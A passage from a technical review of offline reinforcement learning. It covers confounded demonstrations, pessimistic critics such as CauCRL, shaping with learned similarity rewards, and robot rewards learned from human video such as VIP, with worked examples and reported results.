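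What the learner can calculate is a worst case. It trusts the data for the share of visits in which the demonstrator took the action and assumes the worst for the rest. For the careful demonstrator this gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The bound equals the true success rate because stepping forward would have failed every time the demonstrator waited. If the demonstrator also waited on 40% of the visits with favorable wind, it would step forward on only 30% of all visits. The bound would fall to 0.3, while the true rate would stay at 0.5.

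A tighter bound requires an assumption about how strongly the hidden variable influences the demonstrator. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, assume that knowing the hidden variable can raise or lower the odds of an action by at most a factor of Γ. The less careful demonstrator's odds of stepping forward are even overall, nine to one in a favorable wind, and one to nine in an unfavorable one, so the correct Γ is 9. The table shows the resulting bounds for this demonstrator.

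| Assumed limit Γ | Lower bound on success when stepping forward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.45 |

With the limit set at Γ = 3, the supposed lower bound is above the true rate of 0.5. The learner cannot tell from the data that the limit is too low, because the data fit a weaker influence equally well. Any finite limit also rules out the careful demonstrator, who never steps forward in an unfavorable wind.

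### Training a critic on pessimistic futures

Huang, Bo and Zhang build the worst case into a method called Causal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (CauCRL). The method centers on the counterfactual transition T(s, a, a′, s′), the probability that action a would have led to s′ in situations where the demonstrator actually chose a′. There are two cases for stepping forward in the corridor.

| The demonstrator's choice | Share of visits | Where a step forward would have led | In the data? |
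|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 50% | The goal | Yes |
| Wait | 50% | The lava | No |

Averaging over the demonstrator's choices gives the imposed transition:

P_a(s′ | s) = Σ P(a′ | s) · T(s, a, a′, s′), summed over a′.

The data determine T only when a and a′ are the same. Any T that agrees with the data in those cases belongs to the compatible set, whatever it predicts elsewhere. Huang and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the lowest value of a policy over this set cannot exceed the policy's true value, because the set includes the true T. The proof, like the formula for the weights, assumes that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step.

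With continuous actions, the demonstrator almost never repeats the same action, so the data alone determine almost nothing about counterfactual outcomes. The method therefore assumes that similar actions have similar counterfactual outcomes. If the learner's action and the demonstrator's differ by a distance of 0.1 and the smoothness constant L is 2, the predicted distribution of next states can differ by at most 0.2 from the one recorded for an action in between. This difference is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The assumption would fail at a hidden trapdoor, where moving one centimeter further changes the outcome completely.

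CauCRL then trains as follows.

1. Fit a model of how often the demonstrator chooses each action in each state.
2. Fit a transition model that takes the state, the learner's action a and the demonstrator's action a′. Where a = a′, train it to match the recorded next states. Where they differ, train it toward states from negative demonstrations, which show what happens when someone acts badly.
3. Simulate trajectories from recorded states. At each step, draw a′ from the first model, the next state from the second, and the next action from the policy in training.
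4. Train the contrastive critic with the simulated future states as positive examples, improve the policy, and repeat.

Even at the first step, a′ must be drawn, because reusing the recorded action would make a and a′ equal and bring back the biased transition. In the simplified corridor, half of the draws for a step forward are "wait" and send the agent into the lava. The critic therefore learns a value of 0.5 for stepping forward and ranks the detour higher.

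The learned model only approximates the worst case. It comes close when the negative demonstrations are mostly failures the agent can't recover from. If the demonstrations contain many ordinary states, the model may be too optimistic, and the proven lower bound no longer applies.

An unrestricted worst case has the opposite problem, because it penalizes rare actions. If the demonstrator starts down the detour in 5% of visits, the bound for that action is at most 0.05, however safe the detour is. In the corridor experiment, only 48 of 1,000 demonstrations took the safe route. The corridor model avoids much of this penalty by treating the result of every action except stepping forward as certain and known. This assumption is prior knowledge about where the confounding can occur, which the demonstrations alone would not supply.

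### Results on three tasks

In the full corridor task, the short route takes about 13 steps and the safe one about 39. The wind is milder than in the simplified version, blowing from each direction 10% of the time and otherwise staying still. A south wind would push the agent into the lava at six places along the short route, so the demonstrator waits at those places until it passes. All 1,000 demonstrations reach the goal. Bo, Zhang and Gursoy (2026) had earlier used similar grids with lava and an unrecorded wind in *Counterfactual Bootstrap for Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

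The second task is a point maze whose short route crosses three swamp cells. Each cell is active 30% of the time and traps an agent that enters it. The third is an ant maze with two rockfall zones, each of which becomes active in 40% of episodes. The table gives average success rates in percent over five random seeds.

| Method | Windy corridor | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CauCRL | 92 | 100 | 82 |
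| Contrastive RL | 51 | 35 | 63 |
| GCIQL | 51 | 35 | 62 |
| HIQL | 51 | 18 | 41 |
| Cloning | 59 | 35 | 50 |

The failures match the hidden odds. A 90% chance of passing each of six places gives about a 53% chance of passing them all, and a 70% chance of passing each of three swamp cells gives a 34% chance. At γ = 0.99, the discount used in the corridor, the safe route is worth about 0.68. The short route is worth about 0.45 to the learner, but the demonstrations make it look worth almost 0.89.

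CauCRL took the safe route in every test episode in the corridor and the point maze. Its advantage is harder to interpret in the ant maze, where one of GCIQL's five runs reached 91%, above CauCRL's best run of 88%.

In the comparison, CauCRL also has information that the other methods lack. In the corridor, its transition model learned from 1,000 additional trajectories of a random policy. In the ant maze, it learned from 300 episodes in which the experimenters overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and a rock hit the ant. Those episodes show directly what happens when someone imposes the action. Collecting them on a real robot would require causing the accidents that the method is supposed to prevent.

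The point maze is a fairer test because every method trained on the full dataset, including 1,451 episodes that ended in the swamp. The baselines still took the short route across the swamp, because most crossings in the data came from demonstrators who could see which cells were active, which made crossing look safer than it was. However, CauCRL's model of the demonstrator used only the expert episodes, so it had to be told which episodes were expert.

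The ant maze also departs from the theory because its rockfall schedule is set once per episode rather than reset at each step. Bruns-Smith shows that when a hidden variable persists, earlier states and actions carry information about it, so the recorded state is no longer enough to predict the next one. Existing bounds for this case are extremely loose. Persistent hidden variables are also common. For example, a patient's income rarely changes between hospital visits.

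### Temporal-difference and quasimetric methods inherit the error

TD learning can replace the demonstrator's next action, but it still takes the next state from the data. Every recorded step forward in the corridor leads to the goal, so with the loss that Zheng and colleagues derived, the critic gives that action a value of 1 whichever policy acts afterwards. Their method assumes that the recorded transitions also hold for other policies, though they describe it as counterfactual reasoning about data from those policies.

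GCIQL and HIQL both learn by TD, and both took the dangerous route in the corridor. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) found a similar problem in Pong. Their demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learner couldn't see the opponent. The demonstrator tended to aim for the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the center looked better than they were. A standard deep Q-network trained on these games never learned to play well. But a network that practiced directly with the restricted view also failed, so the missing information made the game hard even without confounding.

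Li and colleagues built the worst case into the TD target. The target uses the recorded next state for the recorded action, but for every other action it uses the lowest possible reward and the worst next state among a random sample. Their method outperformed standard deep Q-networks on twelve Atari games with restricted views. A TD version of the contrastive objective could similarly draw its next states from a pessimistic model, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

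Quasimetric methods have the same weakness, although Huang and colleagues did not test any. Wang and colleagues' QRL limits the distance across each recorded step to at most 1, so it treats a step forward as a reliable link to the goal. Myers and colleagues' TMD averages over chance outcomes, which handled the luck at B. But the average covers only the outcomes in the data, and the demonstrator avoided all the bad ones. At γ = 0.9, TMD's exact solution gives the step forward a distance of 0.105, but the correct distance is −log(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.799. The five-step detour has a distance of 0.527, so the agent again wrongly chooses the step forward. Full coverage of states and actions, which TMD's theorem requires, would not change this, because the wind is not part of the state or the action.

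### When the recorded transitions can be trusted

The bias disappears if the hidden variable does not affect either the demonstrator's choice of action or where the action leads. Random actions meet the first condition. A robot that picks its directions at random steps into bad winds as often as good ones, so its data reflect the true odds. Hidden intentions usually meet the second, because an operator's plan doesn't change what a given motor command does to the arm, so each recorded step is still accurate data for a TD learner.

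The simplest safeguard is to record all the information the demonstrator used. If the data included the wind, the critic could learn separate values for stepping forward in favorable and unfavorable winds. The learner would also need to sense the wind when it acts. Recording everything is difficult with human demonstrators, who may see an obstacle from an angle that no camera covers or respond to what they feel in their hands, which video does not capture.

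The learner does not always need the same sensors as the demonstrator. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns, which a self-driving car without a microphone can't detect. In the paper's model, the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds. A car with cameras facing all three ways can infer whether a horn sounded and match the driver's perfect score. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

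## How a similarity reward takes on the demonstrator's habits

The critics in the earlier sections ranked actions. A learned score can also serve as a reward. At each step, the agent receives a number that depends on how close its state is to the goal, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most reward. Such a score can be learned from video because it doesn't require recorded actions.

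To get one, leave the action out of the critic's inputs and train it as before. By the argument that Eysenbach and colleagues used for actions, the optimal score under the binary loss is

S(s) = log [ p^β(g | s) / p(g) ],

where p^β(g | s) is the discounted probability of finding the demonstrator at g, given that it is now at s. If this probability counts the present moment too, the goal itself scores higher than the state next to it.

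At the fork, B is one step from G and C is two steps away. But the demonstrator goes on from B only 5% of the time, so the probability at B is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, while at C it is 0.81. C scores higher than B by log(0.81/0.045) = log 18 ≈ 2.89, even though it is further from the goal.

The table gives each score minus the goal's own score, which is the subtraction Myers and colleagues use to get their successor distance. These values are for the case where half of the recorded trips turn left at A.

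| State | Fewest steps to G | Discounted probability of G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| C | 2 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| A | 2 | 0.385 | −0.96 |
| B | 1 | 0.045 | −3.10 |

The exact score of the dead end X is minus infinity, which a network can only approximate with a large negative number.

### Habits that raise or lower the score

If the demonstrator continues toward the goal on a fraction q of its visits, the score changes by log q. This term accounts for 3.00 of the 3.10 at B.

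Delays also lower the score, by −log γ for each extra step. This is 0.105 at γ = 0.9 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99. A ten-second pause in a recording with 20 images per second adds 200 steps. At γ = 0.99, the pause lowers the score of every earlier state by 2.01, as much as if the demonstrator had abandoned the goal 87% of the time. A detour of the same length has the same effect, whether or not the robot would need to take it.

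When demonstrators always complete subtasks in the same order, a similarity reward can give a good state a low score. Suppose people laying a table always put down the plate before the cup, and a cup is on the table without a plate only when someone is clearing up. The cup alone then gets a low score for the goal of a laid table, although adding the plate would take no longer than adding a cup to a plate.

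The score also depends on how often the demonstrators visited the goal. A rarer goal raises every state's score by the same amount, as it does with the critic's scores for actions. This shift does not change the order of the states, but it can matter when the agent receives the score itself as a reward.

Scores defined differently reflect different habits of the demonstrator. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) trains a network to predict how many steps a policy took between two states it visited in the same trajectory. This distance increases if the demonstrator delays on the way from B to G, but trips from B to X don't affect it because they never reach G. The distance from B to G is therefore 1 however rarely the demonstrator goes on to G.

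Progress rewards often depend on elapsed time. The simplest training label is the fraction of the recording that has passed, so it varies with the demonstrator's pace. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that the same fully flattened T-shirt can get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) describes the same problem in a task where a robot lays a doll on its back. The demonstrations range from 5.9 to 53 seconds, mostly because some starting poses require a flip.

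In Chen and colleagues' method, people mark the stages of the task, and each stage counts for a share of the progress equal to its average share of the time. Their model sorted 35 of 36 robot attempts correctly into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 27 for the best earlier model, ReWiND, which learns progress from elapsed time. The two models also differ in design, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. The stage labels remove differences between recordings, but not habits that the demonstrators share. If all the demonstrators linger over the flattening, that stage still counts for more of the progress.

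### Adding the score to a goal reward

Whether these habits change what an agent learns depends on how it receives the score. The safest way is to keep a true reward for reaching the goal and add a shaping term,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, called the potential, can be any bounded function of the state, including a learned score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Added up over time with discounting, the terms cancel in pairs:

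γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so the value of every action in a state s shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the best action does not change.

Suppose the agent at the fork gets a reward of 1 for reaching G, and Φ is the score in the table. Without shaping, going left is worth 0.9 and going right 0.81. Shaping adds −1.84 for entering B and 3.10 for leaving it if the agent goes left, and 0.77, 0.12 and 0.11 if it goes right. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.96 on either path, so left stays ahead by 0.09.

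The habits can still slow learning down. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values have the potential added to them. An agent at the fork therefore learns as if its initial estimates included B's low potential, which comes from the demonstrator's habits. With a learning rate of 1, the first left turn lowers that action's estimate to 0.9 × (−3.10) = −2.79. A second trip through B to G corrects it to 0.9, but an agent that explores little may take a long time to make that trip.

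The theorem's conditions are easy to break in practice. The γ in the shaping term must be the agent's own discount factor, and the potential must be bounded, so an exact score of minus infinity at X cannot serve as the potential. If an episode ends after T steps, a term γ^T · Φ(s_T) is left over, which can favor some endings over others unless the potential is zero at the end. Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other added reward may change the optimal policy.

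*Event2Reward* (2026) uses this form, adding a multiple of γp′ − p to the task reward, where p and p′ are the predicted progress before and after a step. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it too, but also counts the task as successful when the learned model predicts progress of at least 0.95. Shaping cannot change the best policy for that success signal, but if the model predicts 0.95 for an unfinished task, the signal rewards the wrong result.

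### Using differences without a goal reward

An agent that receives only γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) has no reason to prefer any policy, because all of them give −Φ(s₀). Many systems instead use the plain difference S(s′) − S(s) as the whole reward. If the agent does not discount, these differences cancel as well:

[S(s₁) − S(s₀)] + [S(s₂) − S(s₁)] + … + [S(s_T) − S(s_{T−1})] = S(s_T) − S(s₀).

The total reward depends only on where the agent ends up. The agent loses 2.15 when it enters B, which has a low score, but gains 3.10 when it moves on to G. Both routes give a total of 0.96, so the agent is indifferent between them, and going in circles gains nothing. A deadline would break the tie in favor of the short route, because after two steps the agent going left is at G, while the agent going right has only reached D.

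The demonstrator's habits then affect the agent only through the scores of the states where an episode could end. An agent that cannot reach G before the episode ends does better by stopping at C than at B. If the data mix several kinds of demonstrator, the goal itself might not have the highest score. Suppose half of all recorded visits to g come from people who pass through and never return, and the other half from people who stay. The discounted probability of being at g, starting from g, is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. If only the people who stay use a certain doorway one step before g, the probability starting from the doorway is 0.9. The doorway scores higher by log(0.9/0.55) ≈ 0.49, so an agent that receives score differences does best by stopping there.

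### When the route counts

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount, and then the plain differences no longer cancel completely. Write out the discounted sum and collect the terms for each state:

Σ γ^t [S(s_{t+1}) − S(s_t)], summed over t ≥ 0
= Σ γ^(t−1) S(s_t), summed over t ≥ 1, − Σ γ^t S(s_t), summed over t ≥ 0
= (1−γ) Σ γ^(t−1) S(s_t), summed over t ≥ 1, − S(s₀).

Each state after the first appears once with weight γ^(t−1), as the end of a step, and once with weight −γ^t, as the start of the next. These terms partly cancel, leaving an average of the scores along the route that gives earlier states more weight. A plain difference therefore equals a shaping term plus (1−γ) times the next state's raw score, as Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) note for their own reward in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*.

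At the fork, the left route visits B for one step and then stays at G, for a weighted average reward of 0.1 × (−3.10) = −0.31. The right route's average is 0.1 × (−0.21) + 0.09 × (−0.11) = −0.03, so even an agent that optimizes this reward perfectly takes the detour on the right. The left route scores higher only if the demonstrator continues from B on more than γ^(1+γ), or about 82%, of visits.

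Rewarding the agent with the raw score at every step ranks routes the same way if the agent continues forever, because the sum differs only by a constant and a factor of 1−γ. The table compares the uses of the score.

| What the agent maximizes | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1.86 | 1.77 | Left |
| Undiscounted score differences | 0.96 | 0.96 | Either |
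| Discounted score differences | 0.65 | 0.92 | Right |
| Discounted raw scores | −3.10 | −0.31 | Right |
| Score one step ahead | −3.10 | −0.21 | Right |

The last row describes a planner at A that looks one step ahead and moves to the state with the higher score. It chooses C over B and takes the longer route. If it looked two steps ahead and compared only the final states, it would find G on the left and D on the right, and turn left. But a planner that adds up the scores along the way would still turn right, however far ahead it looked.

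Raw scores can also reward stalling when an episode ends at the goal. If G makes up a tenth of the recorded future states, the raw scores, before subtracting the goal's own, are 2.20 at D and 2.30 at G. An agent that could wait at D would collect 2.20 at every step, a discounted total of 22, while finishing would give it 2.30 once. The rarer the goal is in the data, the more the agent gains by stalling. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the same warning about bonuses that an agent receives at every step. Subtracting the goal's own score helps because every other state in the fork then has a negative score, so waiting lowers the agent's total.

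Discounted differences can discourage an agent from finishing even if the episode continues at the goal. Suppose a robot can hold an object just above its slot, at a progress score of 0.9. Inserting it raises the score to 1, but a failed attempt drops it on the floor, where the score is 0.3 and the robot cannot pick it up again. Trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 86% of the time, whereas a true goal reward would favor trying at any chance of success. Tan and colleagues derive this incentive to stay in good states. On three real-robot tasks, their full method succeeded in 85.0% of attempts, compared with 41.3% without policy-invariant shaping, because the robot learned to reach nearly finished states and stay there. The way an agent receives a score can therefore matter a great deal, even with the same kind of model.

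Current systems still use forms of the reward in which the route affects the return. *Grana* (2026) trains robots offline on discounted sums of plain progress differences. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes LEXA, a method whose reward is the negative of a predicted number of steps. LEXA learns to predict that number from trajectories the agent imagines, so the habits in its reward come mainly from the agent's own policy.

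Refitting the score as the policy improves can remove such habits. *Dynamical Distance Learning* also uses a raw distance as the reward at each step, but measures the distance again for each new policy. It proves that this process converges to shortest paths when transitions are deterministic. Suppose the demonstrator always took ten steps from B to G where one would do. The first improved policy would avoid B, but would take the direct step if it reached B. The new distance from B would then be 1, and the next policy would turn left at A. This requires the agent to collect new trajectories, including some through B. A reward learned once from a fixed set of recordings would still treat B as ten steps from G.

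### Normalized and symmetric similarities

Many similarity rewards are not log ratios. Cosine similarity, for example, lies between −1 and 1, so the scores of two states can differ by at most 2, which is less than the gap of 2.89 between C and B. Training often divides the cosine by a small constant, such as 0.1, so that scores can differ by up to 20. If the reward then uses the undivided cosine, the gap shrinks to 0.289, but C still scores higher than B, so the one-step planner makes the same mistake.

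The training loss can change how the reward ranks states. InfoNCE leaves a free factor in the score, which for a critic without actions is c(s). This factor divides the probability ratio and can differ from state to state. B's ratio is 1/18 of C's, so if c(s) at B is also 1/18 of its value at C, the two states get equal scores. The loss allows this, so the reward may reflect arbitrary differences in c(s) as well as the demonstrator's habits. Training the critic to identify which state led to a given goal avoids this problem, as it does for actions.

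If the same network encodes both the current state and the goal, normalizing the vectors prevents any doorway from scoring higher than the goal, because the cosine of a vector with itself is 1, the highest possible value. Using the straight-line distance between the vectors has the same advantage, since the distance is zero, its minimum, at the goal.

However, both measures are symmetric, so they cannot represent one-way travel. A cup can fall from a table to the floor in one step, but a robot arm that cannot reach the floor will never put it back. The log ratio can be high for the fall and minus infinity for the return, but a symmetric measure must give both the same value. If the recordings contain many falls, training can give the two states similar representations. When the goal is a cup on the table, a cup on the floor then scores almost as high as success, and an agent rewarded with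 raw scores loses little by knocking the cup off. If the score were instead a shaping term added to a true goal reward, the same error would only slow learning. Contrastive critics usually use separate networks for the present state and the goal, which allows the two directions to have different values.

### What experiments have measured

Few experiments have deliberately changed a demonstrator's habits and measured the effect on a learned reward. The closest ones match images of the agent with images from a demonstration instead of using a contrastive critic. They compare images by the cosine similarity between the outputs of a network trained to recognize objects in photographs. This matching makes the reward depend on the demonstrator's pace.

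*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TemporalOT, which rewards an agent for resembling the demonstration at roughly the same time step. The method therefore assumes that the agent moves at about the same speed as the demonstrator. On a simulated basketball task, the success rate fell from 94.4% with the original demonstration to 43.8% with one four times as fast. The faster version kept only every fourth image, and Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing information, so the result does not isolate the effect of pace.

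In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the timing more systematically. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, they kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. Agents trained with TemporalOT earned an average of 11% of the expert's return. In a further test on three tasks, Huey and colleagues added either pauses or accelerations, and any amount of either made TemporalOT perform much worse.

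The agents had learned to give every image in the demonstration an equal share of their time, and often ran out of time before finishing. A pause that fills half of a video would then take up half of the agent's time, so the agent would learn a habit that has nothing to do with the task. Huey and colleagues' alternative, ORCA, rewards the agent for passing through all the demonstrated images in order, at any speed. It earned 50% of the expert's return on the ten tasks. ORCA removes most of the dependence on pace but keeps the order of subtasks, so an agent laying the table would still have to put down the plate before the cup.

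An experiment could test the fork's predictions for contrastive scores by varying only how often the demonstrator continues from B. With exact scores at γ = 0.9, a one-step planner should switch to the short route when that rate reaches 90%, and an agent trained on discounted differences should switch at about 82%. An agent with a goal reward and a shaping term should learn the short route at any rate above zero, though more slowly when the rate is low.

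## Robot rewards learned from videos of people

Videos of people are far more plentiful than robot recordings, which makes them attractive for training a similarity reward. In 2022, Ma and colleagues trained such a reward entirely on first-person videos of everyday activities and used it on robots that did not appear in the videos. Their method, value-implicit pre-training (VIP), is designed to estimate a different value from the one a contrastive score estimates.

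### VIP's problem and its dual

VIP starts from a problem about people: find the human policy that reaches a goal image g quickly without straying far from what people do in the videos. The policy π maximizes

E[r(o, g)] − KL(d^π ‖ d^D).

Here o is a video frame, and the reward r is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. The discounted distribution of frames and actions under the policy is d^π, and the corresponding distribution in the videos is d^D. The KL divergence is zero when the two match and infinite if the policy does something that never occurs in the videos.

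Nobody can solve this problem directly, because the videos do not record the people's actions. But it has a dual, a second optimization problem with the same solution value, in which the unknown is a value function V:

minimize (1−γ) · E[V(first frame, g)] + log E[exp(r(o, g) + γV(o′, g) − V(o, g))].

The second average is over pairs of consecutive frames, o and o′. The first term pushes values down, and the second pushes V(o, g) back up when it is too low given the value of the next frame. Actions drop out of the dual because Ma and colleagues assume deterministic transitions, so the next frame shows the action's full effect.

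### Between the best route and the usual one

Each training goal is the last frame of a stretch of video, so the data for a goal contain only stretches that reached it. At the fork, the 95% of trips through B that went on to X therefore do not count against B when the goal is G. If half of all trips turn left at A, 4.8% of the trips that reach G pass through B.

The table compares the exact solution of the dual with the optimal value and the contrastive score. The optimal value is minus the discounted number of steps to G. The table uses γ = 0.9 and discounts the recorded visits in the same way. The contrastive score has a different scale, so only the ordering of its values can be compared.

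| State | Optimal value | Exact VIP value | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −0.97 | −0.11 |
| B | −1 | −1.39 | −3.10 |
| C | −1.9 | −1.85 | −0.21 |
| A | −1.9 | −2.64 | −0.96 |

The exact VIP value ranks B above C, so a planner at A would correctly turn left. It still ranks B below D, although both are one step from G, because the KL term penalizes rare behavior. The policy that solves the original problem turns left on only 7.0% of trips. VIP's exact target is thus a compromise between optimal and recorded human behavior, and here it is close to the recorded behavior.

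### The loss on video frames

In practice, VIP has no separate network for V. It trains one image encoder, φ, and sets V to minus the distance between two encoded images, d(o, g) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖. Each training example consists of the first frame of a stretch of video, two consecutive frames from the middle, and the last frame, which serves as the goal. The derivation leads to this loss:

(1−γ) · d(first, last) + log of the average of exp(1 + γ · d(next, last) − d(middle, last)).

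The paper prints the two distances inside the exponential with their signs swapped, which does not follow from its own dual. The first term pulls the first and last frames together, and the second pushes each middle frame away from the goal until it is about one step farther away than the next frame. Along a single video, distances that fit this rule equal the discounted number of frames left. At γ = 0.9, that is 1 for one frame, 6.5 for ten frames and never more than 10.

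Replacing V with an encoder distance also changes whose behavior the learned value reflects. In the exact problem, V minimizes the dual while the encoder maximizes it. Once the encoder defines V, only the maximization remains, so V is trained in the opposite direction. The exact dual gives the most weight to recorded steps that bring a person closest to the goal, but the practical loss gives the most weight to steps that leave the person farthest away. If some people go straight to the goal and others wander first, the trained distance is therefore weighted toward the slower people. The VIP values in the table describe the exact problem, and no theorem extends them to the trained network.

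The robot's reward for a step is the drop in distance to the goal, d(o, g) − d(o′, g). As with other rewards based on score differences, the policy that maximizes the discounted sum of this reward may not take the quickest route to the goal.

### What VIP achieved in 2022

Ma and colleagues trained VIP on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos, and then froze the encoder. They first tested the reward in a simulated kitchen, with 12 tasks seen from three camera positions. A planner tried candidate action sequences in the simulator and chose those with the highest reward. With VIP's reward, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 44% when it tried more candidates. With rewards from other image encoders, trying more candidates often made the planner worse, because it found actions that scored well without advancing the task.

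In a second test, agents learned by trial and error and succeeded about 40% of the time with VIP's reward. With the same encoder but a reward only for finishing the task, they solved none of the tasks.

On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues collected about 20 demonstrations per task and trained a policy to imitate them, giving more weight to steps with a high reward. The table gives success rates in percent over ten attempts. R3M is another encoder trained on Ego4D.

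| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push a bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Place a melon | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The reward helped pick out the important steps. But the robot's own demonstrations supplied all the actions, so this was a milder test of the reward than planning in simulation, where the planner could exploit any error in it. An encoder trained with VIP's loss on only the robot demonstrations failed completely, so the human videos contributed something that 20 demonstrations could not.

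### Time order, language and intentions

R3M (Nair et al., 2022) uses time-contrastive learning, which trains the network to place frames from nearby moments closer together than frames from distant moments. It also learns to match videos with written descriptions. The time objective specifies which frames should be closer, but it does not estimate how many steps any policy needs to get from one to another. In a small comparison by Ma and colleagues, VIP's distance to the final frame fell smoothly along a demonstration, while a time-contrastive encoder's distance had many local dips where a planner could get stuck.

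LIV, a 2023 method, aligns images with language so that a sentence can replace the goal image. It was trained on EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person kitchen videos. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) groups LIV with VIP among methods that measure distance to a goal. A sentence makes the goal easier to specify, but the distance still depends on how the people in the videos behaved on the way to the goal.

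Intention-conditioned value functions (ICVF), from Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine's *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023), go further toward optimal values. An ICVF takes the present state, a possible future state and an intention, and estimates how often a person who pursues that intention as well as possible will visit the future state. At the fork, the value of reaching G from B is high for someone who intends to reach G and zero for someone who intends to reach X, whereas a contrastive critic averages over both intentions.

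The videos do not show what people intended, so ICVF takes possible intentions from the outcomes in the data. For each intention, it gives more weight to transitions that look like improvements. V-PTR, also from 2023, uses this approach to pretrain a value function on human video before Q-learning on robot data. Because the robot data include actions, training on them can correct some of the errors learned from the human videos.

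### Skill and luck look the same on video

Suppose people tossing a paper ball at a bin land one toss in twenty. Videos of the successful tosses show a ball in the hand and, a moment later, a ball in the bin. They would look the same if people could always hit the bin but usually chose to aim elsewhere. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the people who missed did the same thing as those who hit.

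VIP assumes deterministic transitions, which implies that choice, not chance, determined which trips reached G. In the version of the fork where one action leads from B to G 5% of the time and to X otherwise, the trips that reached G are unchanged, so the exact VIP value of B is still −1.39. Its true value under the same reward is −9.55, because an agent at B will almost certainly end up at X. When the 5% instead reflects a rare choice, the contrastive score of −3.10 is too low, because an agent at B could choose to go to G.

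TMD can distinguish lucky transitions from skilful ones when actions are recorded. ICVF has no actions to condition on, so it gives both the same extra weight. Human video collections also contain mostly successes, so they may lack the failure rate needed to identify luck. What a person feels or notices off camera is another hidden influence, like the wind in the corridor.

### From a person's value to a robot's

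Even a perfect estimate of how soon a person will reach a goal can be wrong for a robot in the same scene. A person can step closer to a shelf that a fixed arm cannot reach, or steady a jar with one hand while opening it with the other. People also work at their own pace. A head-mounted camera turns with its wearer, so the image can change a lot without any progress on the task. Video does not show how hard a hand is squeezing or whether an object is starting to slip.

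In *ImMimic*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025) measured part of this gap by converting human hand movements from video into robot movements and comparing them with demonstrations by people controlling the robot remotely. The table gives the average distance between the two as a score that combines position and orientation.

| Robot hand | Average distance from human movements |
|---|---|
| Fin Ray gripper, two fingers | 0.065 |
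| Robotiq gripper, two fingers | 0.066 |
| Ability Hand, five fingers | 0.075 |
| Allegro Hand, four fingers | 0.078 |

The robot hands that look more human were farther from human movement. Liu and colleagues suggest that how the hand is mounted and the arm's geometry also matter. Policies benefited more from human video when the distance between robot and human movement was smaller. The distance measure does not include force or pace. It leaves out pace because it first matches each moment of human movement with the most similar moment of robot movement.

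The failures show more directly how a value estimate learned from people can mislead. The Ability Hand never succeeded at hammering in ten attempts, because its short thumb let the index finger touch the hammer and twist the grasp. The Allegro Hand could not grip the heavy hammer firmly enough and was too large to hold a spatula well. Even human operators succeeded in at most 30% of their hammering attempts with these two hands. A person can start using a hammer within reach in a second or two, so a reward learned from people would give that state a high score for the Ability Hand, even though the hand had no recorded success from it.

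The difference in appearance between people and robots adds to the problem. In *Masquerade*, Lepert, Fang and Bohg (2025) replaced the people's arms in kitchen videos with a drawn two-armed robot. They discarded frames with too much camera movement, and their robot hands could not reproduce every human grasp. Policies trained with the edited videos averaged 74% in unfamiliar kitchens, compared with 12% for the baselines. Performance dropped steeply when they used the original videos instead.

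More video can also fail to help if the action labels are poor. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on up to 5,000 hours of first-person video. When they estimated actions by hand tracking, robot success rose between 1,000 and 3,000 hours but fell to 55.0% at 5,000, the same as with no human video. They suspect that tracking errors caused the decline. With latent actions, which encode the visual change between frames, success rose from 63.3% to 85.0%.

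These three studies trained policies, so they measure gaps in actions and images. None compared a value learned from people with the robot's true value.

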